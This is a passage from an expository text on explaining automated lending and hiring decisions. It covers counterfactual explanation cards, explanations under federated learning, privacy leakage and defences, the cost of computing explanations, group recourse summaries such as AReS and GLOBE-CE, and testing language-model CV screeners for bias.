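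A counterfactual is also informative if it comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would alter the decision. In the loan model, the nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 1.8, so any smaller change would leave our applicant refused. A solver can guarantee this when the model is a weighted sum, but the usual search methods used on complex models can't.

Günther and colleagues assume perfect calculation and ignore how people read explanations, which only strengthens their negative results. But their measure shows only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is. The results also depend heavily on what the reader already knows, and an overseer can often find out something about the type of model.

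They find it hard to imagine that such explanations, in their present form, could be appropriate for auditing, regulation or use under the AI Act. That objection is too strong for a reviewer who only wants to know whether correcting one figure would change one decision, because she can enter the corrected figure and check the result. But it is fair for an applicant, who has to plan with figures she can't know exactly, and for a regulator who wants to judge the whole model from a few letters.

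### Explanation cards

The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026 are meant to supply the missing information. The provider writes a card by examining how the model behaves near the applicant's data and near the counterfactual. The cards cover three properties that people tend to take for granted.

In the table, f is the model's score, t is the threshold, and l and u are lower and upper limits for each feature. The example assumes the lender suggests savings of 15, 11 more than our applicant has.

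| Property | Condition | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Starting from an approved case, f stays at t or above however much one feature increases | More savings or more income never leads to a refusal |
| Stability of the counterfactual | f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u, limits that surround the counterfactual | She will get the loan with savings above 14.5, an income above 38.75 and no more than one missed payment |
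| Stability around the input | f(x) < t ≤ f(x + suggested change) for every x between l and u, limits that surround the applicant's data | Applicants with one missed payment, an income of 39 to 50 and savings of 3.5 to 9 are below the threshold now but would reach it with 11 more in savings |

The lender couldn't state any such limits around "savings of 14". That suggestion brings her exactly to the threshold of 2.4, so the smallest shortfall in savings or income would undo it. Any search that stops at the threshold produces suggestions with this weakness. Saving 1 more would give her some room for error but increase the distance from 2.0 to 2.2.

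Two theorems connect the cards to the earlier work on informative explanations. Both assume that the reader knows only that the model's score has no sudden jumps and lies between 0 and 1, and that no part of the range of possible data is empty. Together they show that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with either kind of stability and uninformative otherwise, even with monotonicity.

The difference is whether the statement covers a region or only a line. "Any savings above 14 will do, if nothing else changes" describes a line, and random cases have no chance of falling exactly on it. A range for every feature describes a region. Some random cases will fall inside it, so the statement rules out all the models that would refuse people there. The theorem holds for a region of any size, even one too small to be useful, so the card has to state the limits to show the applicant how much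 room she has.

The card for German credit data, described earlier, shows how a provider can find these limits. The model is a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are younger than 26.5. The answers that lead to each end of the tree set limits on the features. Günther and colleagues used DiCE to find a counterfactual, savings of 100 marks, which lands at an approved end of the tree. The limits at that end gave them the card's conditions on savings and checking accounts. To find the people the advice applies to, they took the limits at the applicant's own end of the tree and kept only the cases that the same change would move to the approved end. According to the card, these are applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and savings of less than 100 marks.

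An applicant of 26 may turn 27 before she has saved the money, and the card still doesn't show whether that would matter. It gives only a general warning about changes in other features, although the cards are supposed to cover cases like this.

A second card, for a model that predicts income, shows why monotonicity needs checking. The card's advice to a person with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. Working more than 32 hours would also be fine, but the advice is valid only if her education doesn't go beyond a master's. A doctorate might therefore undo the result, which few people would have guessed from the counterfactual alone.

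The cards for SHAP deal with a different misreading. In one example, which uses a random forest, age counts in favour of some of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours and against others, even when they are about the same age. A single SHAP value would not show this. The card plots the values for all 50 neighbours and a band that shows how much the prediction can change when age changes. If the band is wide, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to judge what a different age would do.

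Both cards for counterfactuals explain a single decision tree, so a program can read the limits directly from the tree. For a large network or a random forest, the provider would need another way to establish that every case within the limits gets the same decision, and the limits might be very narrow. The cards also haven't been tested on users, so it is unclear whether applicants would read the conditions or stop at the suggested amount.

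A card also describes only the model it was made for. If the weight on savings falls to 0.08, our applicant scores 2.2 with savings of 15, even though she has met every condition on her card. The lender should put a date and a model version on each card and tell applicants when a new model makes it invalid.

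## What happens when data and models are split between organisations?

A lender can put a model version on an explanation only if it knows which models produced the decision. It may not know this when other organisations supply some of the data or do part of the calculation. They can work together in several ways:

- In horizontal federated learning, organisations that hold the same features about different people train one model without pooling their records. Several banks could do this with their own borrowers.
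- In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different features of the same people train one model. A bank might contribute savings and an employer pay.
- In a chain, one firm's score feeds another firm's decision, and neither needs to know how the other's calculation works.

### A bank and a credit bureau

Suppose a chain of two organisations produced our applicant's refusal. A credit bureau holds her payment record and sends the bank a single number, −0.6. The bank adds 1.6 for her income and 0.4 for her savings, gets 1.4 and refuses her. Its search for a counterfactual treats the bureau's number as fixed, because the bank can't change it and doesn't know what produced it. The search returns 10 more in savings, so her letter reads "with savings of 14 you would have been approved". She doesn't learn that the bureau's record lowered her score by 0.6.

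The bureau can tell the applicant about the missed payment and correct the record if it is wrong. But it doesn't know the bank's weights or threshold, so it can't tell her whether a correction would get her the loan. With the correction, she would score 2.0 and still be refused. The nearest counterfactual, a clean record with savings of 8, changes both the bureau's data and the bank's, and neither firm can find it alone.

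The split is worse for an applicant with an income of 50, savings of 4 and one missed payment, who scores 1.8. If the bureau recorded the missed payment by mistake, correcting it would raise her score to 2.4 and get her the loan. The bank would instead tell her in its letter to save 6 more, and she could spend a year making up for the bureau's mistake.

One extra number from the bureau would solve this. If an applicant disputes a record, the bureau could also send the bank the number it would have sent without that record. The bank would run its model again with 0 in place of −0.6 and tell our original applicant that she also needs 4 more in savings. The bank would learn a little more about her file, so she might have to consent.

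Real chains of organisations are often longer. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot describe decisions that emerge from models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions controlled by different organisations. The organisation that must explain the decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The Dun & Bradstreet case began with a short chain of this kind.

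### Explaining a model that no one holds whole

If the bank and the bureau used vertical federated learning instead, each would turn its own features into intermediate numbers, and a server would combine these into a prediction. No party would see the others' raw data, so none could compute SHAP values for all the features by itself.

*Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (2019) avoids this problem by treating all the partner's features as a single feature. To measure their joint effect, the partner sets them all to reference values and the parties run the model again. Our applicant's explanation would then show −0.4 for income, −0.8 for savings and −0.3 for "bureau data".

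Merging the features protects the partner's secrets but can hide a problem. Suppose the bureau also records how long people have had credit, and our applicant's long history adds 0.3 compared with the average. This cancels out the effect of the missed payment, so "bureau data" gets a score of zero. A case reviewer would conclude that the bureau's file didn't matter and never ask about the missed payment. *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration* (2022) also merges features when one partner asks for an explanation, but allows a third party to request attributions for the complete set, and a regulator should insist on them.

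Organisations need to search their data jointly to find a counterfactual. *Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI* (Berning, Dunning and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for vertically split data. The program searches the parties' combined records for the one closest to the person's own that has a different label, such as "approved". In the loan example, the bank could work out its part of the distance to each customer and the bureau could work out the rest. For a customer with an income of 40, savings of 8 and a clean record, the bank's part is 0.8 and the bureau's is 1, which add up to the total of 1.8.

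The organisations can add up their parts of a calculation without revealing them to each other. Berning and colleagues combine homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing separately, such as 1 into 7 and −6. They report that the encryption doesn't reduce accuracy and that their full implementation scales to thousands of records. That is enough for a working prototype, but a national credit bureau may hold records on millions of people.

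### Fairness across several data holders

Vertical splitting also makes discrimination harder to find, because one party may hold a proxy for a protected trait while another holds the trait itself. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank, an employer and a bureau that train a lending model together and want its decision about a 25-year-old not to depend on her age.

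SCC-VFL starts with a summary of the trait, in this case age, with noise added to hide individual values. Each party tests whether the summary helps it predict its own features. Features that it helps predict may be affected by age, so people decide which may legitimately vary with age and which count as proxies. For each applicant, the program generates a version from the other age group by changing only the permitted features. Training penalises the model when the applicant and the generated version get different predictions.

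On German credit data, the predicted decision differed between the two versions for 0.09% of people, compared with 0.68% under the best of four other methods. When the data were unevenly distributed, these figures rose to 0.12% and 6.24%. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than the best alternative's.

A low flip rate doesn't show that the proxies have no influence, because the generated versions leave them unchanged and a separate part of the training tries to stop them from revealing age. The rate also depends on how people classified the features, so an overseer should ask for the list of classifications and the reasons for them. Applicants get nothing to read, because SCC-VFL changes the model rather than explaining it.

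### Why partners explain one model differently

In horizontal federated learning, each bank trains the shared model on its own borrowers' data and sends the new weights to a server. The server averages them, usually giving larger datasets more influence, and sends the result back for another round. At the end, every bank has the same model, but they can still explain the same decision differently.

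SHAP compares an applicant with a background dataset, and each bank has only its own customers' data. Our applicant's savings therefore get a SHAP value of −0.8 at a bank where customers' average savings are 12, but +0.2 at one where the average is 2.

This problem affects counterfactuals less, because savings of 14 would change the shared model's decision at either bank. But the banks may still choose different counterfactuals if each measures distance by the spread of its own customers' data.

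The obvious remedy is a common background dataset. The review *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no version of SHAP for background data spread over several sites. Ducange and colleagues (2026) have since proposed one in *Federated SHAP*. For tabular data, the parties jointly sort their records into clusters and use a summary of the clusters as the background. This brought the explanations up to three times closer to the SHAP values that pooled data would give than randomly generated backgrounds did.

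A common background can't remove differences that arise in training. *Exploring Explainability in Federated Learning* (2026) compares models that predict brain age from data collected at many sites. The federated models gave different attributions from centrally trained ones, even for the same data and task. Uneven data across the sites made the explanations less consistent, while including more sites in each training round made them more stable. An overseer who has examined a centrally trained prototype therefore can't assume that her findings apply to the federated version.

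### Making the explanations agree

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes xFedAlign, a method that tries to bring the partners' attributions closer together during training. Each partner trains a small model to imitate the shared one, computes attributions from the imitation, and sends the largest of these to the server with some noise added. The server returns the median for each feature, and each partner adjusts its imitation to move its attributions towards the medians.

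The researchers measure drift by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each partner's attributions and a common reference. The divergence is 0 when the two are identical and about 0.69 when they have no features in common. The table gives results for eight partners with unevenly distributed data. "Separate" means each partner explained the model on its own.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary federated training | Accuracy, xFedAlign | Drift, separate | Drift, xFedAlign |
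|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.0% | 93.0% | 0.110 | 0.076 |
| News topics | 70.7% | 71.0% | 0.263 | 0.166 |
| Census income | 79.7% | 79.9% | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| German credit | 31.5% | 72.5% | 0.072 | 0.012 |

The gain in accuracy on German credit data is doubtful because something had probably gone wrong in training the ordinary model used for comparison. That model chose between two possible answers and was right only 31.5% of the time, so reversing all its predictions would give 68.5% accuracy.

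The extra communication is small. For the digits, each partner sends 128 pixels for each of ten classes, using 10 bits to identify each pixel and 8 bits for its score. That comes to 2,880 bytes a round, whereas the model has about 1.2 million parameters.

It is less clear that alignment caused the lower drift. In a separate test on the digits, switching off alignment raised drift only from 0.084 to 0.093, while removing the noise added for privacy raised it to 0.133. Wasif and colleagues suggest that a little noise smooths out each partner's peculiarities before the server takes the median.

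Agreement also isn't evidence that the explanations are right. The alignment changes only the imitations, not the shared model, and the researchers warn that it doesn't guarantee fairness or causal faithfulness. It wouldn't make two banks suggest the same counterfactual either, because it works only on attributions.

A dishonest partner can also distort the shared explanation. When a fifth of the partners sent manipulated attributions, about 38% of the 128 most important pixels changed under the other methods, compared with less than 2% under xFedAlign. When two fifths did so, xFedAlign did no better than the other methods.

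### Using counterfactuals to compare partners

Counterfactuals can help to find a partner that is attacking the shared model. In *Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024), the server generates counterfactuals from each partner's model for the same test cases. Models that draw the line between decisions in similar places produce similar counterfactuals. The server measures how much the partners' counterfactuals differ and plots the partners on a map, where attackers tend to move away from the others as training goes on.

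Federated training didn't make the counterfactuals worse. On diabetes data, 99.9% of them changed the model's decision, the same share as with pooled data. When each partner trained alone, only 87.6% did. The researchers also used the map to give suspicious partners less influence on the shared model. When some partners trained on reversed labels, this raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over the best standard defence.

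The same rule gives less influence to partners whose counterfactuals are far from everyone else's, so it could penalise an honest partner, such as a lender that differs from the others because it serves recent immigrants. An overseer could use the map to decide which partners to question, but not to conclude that one of them is cheating. The server also needs its own test data. And the counterfactuals may consist of the model's internal numbers, which no applicant could understand.

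### What explanations give away

Organisations split their data partly to keep it private, but an explanation can reveal the model, its training data or another customer's record.

A nearest counterfactual shows where the threshold is, while a refusal alone shows only that the applicant is below it. Suppose a rival lender knows that the savings our applicant needs are a whole number of thousands between 5 and 20. With yes-or-no answers, it would need four test applications to find the figure, halving the range each time, but with a counterfactual it would need only one. *What If, But Privately* (2025), a paper on retrieving counterfactuals privately, cites three papers on rebuilding a model from its counterfactuals, including one on an attack called DualCF.

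Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This would reveal something sensitive if, for example, everyone in the data had defaulted. Models often make more confident predictions about people whose records they were trained on. These people may be further from the decision threshold, so an unusually distant counterfactual can be a clue that a person's record was in the training data.

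Wasif and colleagues tested membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data, on the xFedAlign digits. The attacker used the model's predictions rather than its explanations. With unevenly distributed data, it correctly identified members at most 1.5 percentage points more often than it mistook non-members for members. With xFedAlign, the gap was 0.4 points. Both gaps are small, but the test didn't measure how much a counterfactual would help the attacker.

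The numbers that partners exchange during training can also reveal personal information. In tests of SCC-VFL on German credit data, an attacker tried to infer from these numbers whether people were above or below a certain age. The attacker succeeded about 62% of the time with the other methods and 57.9% of the time with SCC-VFL, compared with 50% for guessing.

The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. For the noisy summary in SCC-VFL, the guarantee is

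ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / σ

Here ε limits how much one record can affect what an observer sees, and a smaller value means more privacy. δ is roughly the chance that this limit fails. σ is the size of the noise relative to the most one record can change the published figure. With ε at 0.5 and δ at 0.00001, σ is about 9.7. The guarantee covers the summary but not the numbers exchanged later in training.

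Noise of this size makes little difference to a count of 3,000 applicants, but it can make one person's explanation wrong. If the lender added even slight random noise to "savings of 14", half its letters would give a sum too small to get the loan. Rounding up to 15 would hide the exact threshold and keep the advice valid, though the applicant would have to save 1 more. *Balancing Explainability Strength And Privacy* (2026) proposes adding only as much noise to counterfactuals as a chosen privacy limit requires.

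CERN's *The Interplay Between Explainability and Differential Privacy in Federated Healthcare* reports that noise added for privacy did much more harm to predictions and explanations at hospitals with unusual, varied data than at those with standardised data. Maps of the important parts of medical images often became useless under strong privacy settings.

Re-identification is the most direct danger when a program returns a real person's record as the counterfactual, as FACE can. Suppose a joint search returns a customer with an income of 52, savings of 11 and one missed payment. A bank clerk may recognise the customer from the first two figures and learn about the missed payment, which only the bureau knew. Encrypting the search doesn't prevent this, because the clerk still sees the result.

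A range such as "an income of 50 to 55, savings of 10 to 15 and no more than one missed payment" is safer because it could describe many customers. Everyone within it would be approved, since the lowest possible score is 2.4. With a more complicated model, the provider would have to check that this holds.

### Who can reconstruct the decision?

An overseer who wants to test an explanation has to run the model again, and the arrangement determines whose help she needs.

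| Arrangement | Who can rerun the decision? | What should the overseer ask for? |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Any partner that kept the right version of the model | The application and model version from the lender that decided, and the server's record of how much influence each partner had |
| Vertical | Nobody alone | Each party's features and its part of the model, and from the server the part that combines them |
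| Chain | Each firm, for its own step | The record, formula version and number sent from the bureau, and from the bank the number received, its own data, weights and threshold, and any change a manager made |

In the EU, a data protection authority can demand information from each organisation that handles the personal data, so it doesn't have to accept a bank's answer that only the credit bureau has the information. But the operator of a server that only averages model weights might argue that it handles no personal data. The authority also can't obtain records if nobody kept them.

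Missing records are common, according to Jankov and Piernot. Firms often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, and retraining can make an old explanation false.

Even a correction can destroy evidence. If the bureau deletes the missed payment in July and keeps no copy of the old file, it can no longer show why it sent −0.6 in June. The bank still has the number but can't explain it. An overseer can check for this before any dispute arises by asking both firms to reproduce an old refusal. The bureau should get the −0.6 that the bank received, and the bank should get 1.4.

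## Can thousands of decisions be explained at once?

Reproducing one old refusal takes a single run of the model, but explaining every refusal a large lender sends takes far more computing, and somebody then has to read the results. An overseer who spends one minute on each of 10,000 letters needs 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and may still not know whether one district fares worse than another.

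### The cost of searching

Suppose a lender wants a counterfactual for each of a million decisions. If each search makes a thousand queries to the model and a query takes a millisecond, the job takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days on one processor. A hundred processors would finish in under three hours, so the job is probably feasible unless the lender's model or search program is much slower. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran seven search programs under the same conditions, and the slowest took 474 seconds on average, 40 times as long as the fastest.

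A thousand queries to the model will usually find some counterfactual, but not necessarily the nearest. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are over a billion possible applicants, and trying them all at a millisecond each would take more than 12 days for each decision explained.

For some models there are much faster methods than trying every case. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects what researchers have proved about each type of model. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Hard" means a fast method would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

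| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a threshold | Easy |
| Single decision tree | Easy |
| Monotonic model | Easy, but listing all counterfactuals is hard |
| Nearest-neighbour model, which copies the decisions on the most similar past cases | Easy for numerical features with straight-line distance, hard for yes-or-no features |
| Neural network | Hard |
| Several trees, weighted sums or networks combined | Hard |

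The loan model is a weighted sum, so its nearest counterfactuals are easy to find. They would be hard to find in general if the lender combined several such models. Even with one weighted sum, they would be hard to find if a neural network also had to classify the altered case as plausible.

Artelt and colleagues prove that no fast program can guarantee even a nearly best counterfactual for neural networks with one hidden layer, combined trees or nearest-neighbour models, if the features are yes-or-no and, as is commonly believed, certain hard problems have no fast solution. They judge a counterfactual by the total of penalty and distance that the search by Wachter and colleagues minimises. Such a program can't guarantee a total within twice the lowest possible one, or even within 2ⁿ times it, where n is the size of the model. The proofs turn a logic puzzle into a model, so that a fast program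 which reliably found good counterfactuals would also solve the puzzle quickly.

These results concern the worst case, and a lender's model is unlikely to encode a logic puzzle. We can also infer little from them about numerical features such as income, and nobody has proved comparable results for causal counterfactuals. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, report that exact methods were efficient in practice on combined trees and neural networks. Their explanations come with a guarantee about the features that the person doesn't change. In the loan model, one such explanation would be "with savings of 30 and still one missed payment, you would have been approved whatever your income". The guarantee requires 26 more in savings, compared with 10 for the ordinary counterfactual. Even with these methods, listing all the closest cases takes a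 lot of computation.

Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of searching for the best one. They argue that some types of model may be unsuitable where an exact answer matters. A regulator who required every lender to report the nearest counterfactual would therefore restrict which models lenders can use, perhaps unintentionally.

### Training a program to answer at once

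A lender can also avoid a separate search for each applicant by training a second program, a generator, to produce counterfactuals. Researchers call such methods amortised because the computation used in training is spread over all later explanations. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023) distinguishes generators built on generative models from those that learn by trial and reward. Training rewards both kinds for small changes that flip the decision, since nobody knows the best counterfactual for each training case and so there are no correct answers to learn from. The trained generator needs only one pass for each applicant, and the one in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) handles a whole batch in one pass.

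If a pass takes a millisecond, a million explanations take about 17 minutes instead of 11.6 days. But a generator never checks its answer against the model, so it can suggest a change that doesn't flip the decision, which a completed search can't do. *CounterNet* (2021) reports that generators trained after the model suit it poorly, so more of their suggestions fail and the changes are larger. The paper proposes training the model and the generator together, which was the only method it tested whose suggestions consistently flipped the decision more than 98% of the time. However, a regulator can't use this method on an existing model, and a lender would have to retrain its decision model to use it.

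Checking each suggestion takes one more query, which adds another 17 minutes in total. If 2% fail, the lender can run the thousand-query search for those 20,000 people in about five and a half hours. The whole job then takes about six hours on one processor, not counting the training. An overseer should ask whether the lender makes this check, because without it those 20,000 people would receive false advice.

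### A few rules for many people

An overseer with 10,000 letters to read needs a summary, however quickly the explanations were computed. But proofs by Amgoud and Cooper imply that one explanation can't always offer something new to everybody. For example, "savings of 14" is no use to a refused applicant who already has 14. Group and global counterfactual methods therefore look for a few changes that would flip many refusals, though not necessarily all.

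Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, judge a set of changes by its size and two other measures:

coverage = people whose refusal is flipped by at least one change / all refused people

average cost = total cost of the cheapest successful change for each of those people / number of those people

Suppose our lender refused 100 people last month, 50 in the northern district and 50 in the south. The table shows how much more in savings, in thousands, each person would have needed to be approved. As before, 5 in savings counts as one unit of cost.

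| Extra savings needed | Cost | South | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 35 |
| 30 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Following the rule "save 10 more" would turn 40 of the 50 refusals in the south into approvals, but only 10 in the north. A manager could infer that a leaflet with this advice would mostly help southerners. A regulator could infer that refused northerners are usually further from approval, and ask why. She couldn't infer discrimination without the tests described earlier.

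She would miss the difference if the lender reported only the average cost, which is 2.0 in both districts because it leaves out everyone the rule doesn't work for.

Other summaries of the same 100 people show how coverage, cost and the number of rules pull against each other:

| Summary | Rules | Coverage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 10 more | 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Save 20 more | 1 | 95% | 4.0 |
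| Save 30 more | 1 | 100% | 6.0 |
| Save 10 more in the south, 20 more in the north | 2 | 85% | 3.1 |
| Save 10 or 20 more, whichever is enough | 2 | 95% | 2.9 |

With a single rule, covering more people requires a larger change, because the same amount has to be enough for people further from the threshold. Adding a second rule reduces this trade-off. The last summary does better than the one by district on both measures, but an applicant can't tell from it which amount applies to her. She can with the district summary, because she knows which district she lives in.

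### How AReS builds its rules

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, the first program to produce such summaries. Each summary is made of rules with an outer condition that describes a group and an inner rule that describes a change, such as "if the applicant lives in the north: if savings are under 5 and income is under 45, then raise savings to between 20 and 25 and keep income under 45".

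AReS first sorts numerical features into ranges and collects combinations of conditions that occur often enough in the data (at least 1% of cases in the experiments). It then joins these into possible rules, often thousands. Finally, it searches for a small set of rules that applies to many people, rarely fails and requires small, easy changes. The user sets the weight of each aim and can choose the groups to compare. In the experiments, a summary could have at most 20 rules and ten groups. Finding the best set is a hard problem in the sense above, so AReS uses an approximate search.

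The costs come from experts, who say which of two features is harder to change. If p is the share of comparisons in which they pick feature i over feature j, the costs β satisfy

p = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

If three out of four experts find income harder to change than savings, the cost assigned to changing income is about 1.1 points higher. Rawal and Lakkaraju used no experts in their experiments and drew the comparisons at random, so their cost figures don't measure real effort.

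Accuracy stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules, which is few enough for a person to read. It also depended heavily on the model. On German credit data, the rules worked for 78% of people refused by a neural network but only 40% of those refused by a random forest.

### One direction, different distances

AReS can take hours to run. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) made it faster by orders of magnitude. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) then changed the form of the explanation, giving everyone in a group the same direction of change but moving each person only as far as needed to change the decision. The altered data are x + kδ, where x is the person's original data, δ is the shared direction and k is the person's own distance.

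GLOBE-CE tries many random directions of the same size, counts how many refusals each would flip, and keeps the one that flips the most. For each person, it then scales that direction by up to a thousand values of k and records the smallest that flips the refusal. A fuller version keeps three directions, choosing each new one by how many more refusals it flips.

In our table, the direction "save more" covers all 100 people at an average cost of 2.8, and no fixed rule does as well. It also shows the gap between the districts, with an average cost of 1.9 in the south and 3.7 in the north.

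Ley and colleagues compared the methods on neural networks trained on two credit datasets, among others. They measured the size of changes to the inputs in units, where one unit is a tenth of a feature's range or one change of category.

| Data | Method | Coverage | Average cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | AReS | 73% | 1.6 | 2,712 seconds |
| German credit | Faster AReS | 72% | 1.4 | 13 seconds |
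| German credit | GLOBE-CE | 85% | 1.2 | 2 seconds |
| US home equity | AReS | 5% | 1.0 | 9,999 seconds |
| US home equity | Faster AReS | 52% | 5.5 | 109 seconds |
| US home equity | GLOBE-CE | 93% | 4.3 | 5 seconds |

AReS requires the smallest changes from applicants in the home equity data only because it works for so few of them, presumably those closest to approval. It can cover more applicants if it runs for several hours.

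Kavouras and colleagues object that GLOBE-CE solves a different problem, because one direction with a separate distance for each person can amount to as many changes as there are people, too many for a reader to take in. When they ran GLOBE-CE on the same home equity data, its coverage for a neural network averaged 43% rather than 93% and varied greatly with how they split the data. Their own program, GLANCE, groups people who are alike or who need similar changes, then picks one change for each group. With four changes, it covered nearly everyone in that test at an average cost of 11.2. Another program covered fewer people, 80%, but at a lower cost of 3.1.

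GLOBE-CE did better in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, where both it and GLANCE had perfect or nearly perfect coverage. AReS flipped only 17% of the decisions on the Adult census data. Because results vary this much, an overseer should ask for the coverage on the lender's own refusals rather than rely on a published figure.

### Letting the overseer choose the balance

All these programs set the balance between coverage and how difficult the suggested changes are before anyone sees the summary. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) presents SOGAR, a newer program that leaves this choice to the reader. SOGAR sorts refused people with a small decision tree and gives each final group one change, which may involve up to three features. This prevents anyone from getting conflicting rules or no rule at all, as could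 happen with AReS.

SOGAR first calculates the effort and result of every permitted change for every refused person. It then combines the results for small groups into results for larger ones, discarding any tree if another requires less effort and has fewer failures. Among the remaining trees, those that require less effort always have more failures. A regulator could compare these trees to see how much more the refused applicants in each district would have to do for 90% of them to get the loan.

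The list is guaranteed to be complete only for trees of the chosen size and the ranges and changes the user allowed. If SOGAR runs out of time, it returns the best trees so far without that guarantee. Chatzis and colleagues report better results than earlier programs on four datasets, and they recovered a known gender bias in the Adult data. Their average costs include people for whom the change fails, unlike those of Kavouras and colleagues, so the two sets of averages aren't comparable.

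### What an average hides

A summary that is accurate for a group can still be wrong for many of its members. Under "save 10 more", 25 southerners would save twice as much as they need to. Under "save 20 more", which has 95% coverage, five northerners would save the money and still get no loan. The figures also don't show who could save that much. A lender can use such a rule to plan a policy, but it should still send each applicant her own explanation.

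Averages can improve even when the lender treats people worse. Suppose it starts deducting 0.5 from every northern score, as in the earlier example of a proxy. The 50 northerners it already refused now each need 5 more in savings than before. The lender also refuses 100 others who used to pass narrowly and who now need at most 5 more. The average cost in the north, with each person saving exactly what she needs, falls from 3.7 to about 2.2, and the coverage of "save 10 more" rises from 20% to 70%, because the newly refused people are close to the threshold. A regulator who compares summaries should therefore ask for the refusal rates as well.

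The search can also create a false difference. If the program happened to find "save 10 more" for one district and "earn 25 more" for another, the second would seem to need a larger change, even if saving 10 would have worked there too. Ley and colleagues argue that comparisons are reliable only between summaries with the highest coverage and the smallest changes. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that errors in AReS may hide a real bias or suggest one that doesn't exist, especially for groups with few people in the data.

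### Tests with readers

Nobody seems to have tested these summaries on the managers or regulators they are meant for. Rawal and Lakkaraju recruited 21 people online and showed them explanations of a model that required twice as many changes from one racial group. 90% of those who read an AReS summary noticed a bias, compared with 20% of those who read averages of individual explanations. In a further test with 36 people, AReS did better for a neural network, but for a simpler model, readers of both kinds of explanation noticed the bias equally often.

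Ley and colleagues tested 24 people with a background in machine learning and analysed the answers of 16. One of their models had rules that were harsher on women, yet most women it refused needed only an easy change, while most men it refused needed a harder one. Seven of the eight people who read the AReS summary said the required changes were biased, but none described the bias correctly. Seven of the eight who read the GLOBE-CE summary described it correctly. The GLOBE-CE summary showed how many people each rule applied to, which an overseer can request from any provider. On a second model, only four of the eight GLOBE-CE readers and none of the AReS readers described the bias correctly. Since people with a background in machine learning can miss a bias even with the better summary, a manager without that background may well miss it too.

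## Can language models be explained this way?

A summary of a lender's refusals at least refers to a fixed list of features, such as income and savings. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, has no such list. Suppose a hospital uses one to screen applications for nursing jobs, giving it the job advert and each applicant's CV. The model writes "interview" or "reject", followed by a paragraph of reasons. It rejects a licensed nurse with three years' experience and gives too little experience as the reason.

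An overseer who doubts this reason can have somebody edit the CV and compare the answers. She can also ask the model what would have changed its answer, or have a specialist alter the numbers inside the model while it processes the CV.

### Why text is harder than a table

Nobody agrees on how to measure the distance between two texts. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use two measures. The first counts edits:

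closeness = 1 − number of edits / length of the longer text

When closeness is measured by counting words, "led a team of nurses" and "joined a team of nurses" score 0.8, although the second describes a more junior person. "Was in charge of several nurses" means nearly the same as "led a team of nurses" but scores only 0.33 against it. The second measure uses another program to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compares the lists. A different program may give a different distance. Since nobody can list every possible CV, it is practically impossible to prove that an edit is the smallest that would work.

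One edit can also change several meanings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, signalled an applicant's race by adding membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college or from a mostly White one of similar standing in the same city. They accept that a college may still suggest prestige or an academic focus. Some edits should also change other parts of a CV, because a nurse with a different degree would probably have had a different career. *LIBERTy* (2026) deals with this by generating artificial CVs from a structural causal model, so that researchers know what else each change affects, but they have no such model for real CVs.

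Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same CV can get an interview one day and a rejection the next. Rewording the instructions can have the same effect. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave one model 50 versions of a question about people's incomes. Its answers were stable except for people close to the border between yes and no. A changed answer for a borderline applicant therefore proves little until someone has repeated the test several times.

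### Changing only the name

The simplest way to apply the flip test to a CV is to change the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. They made 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Each model had to answer yes or no to every profile.

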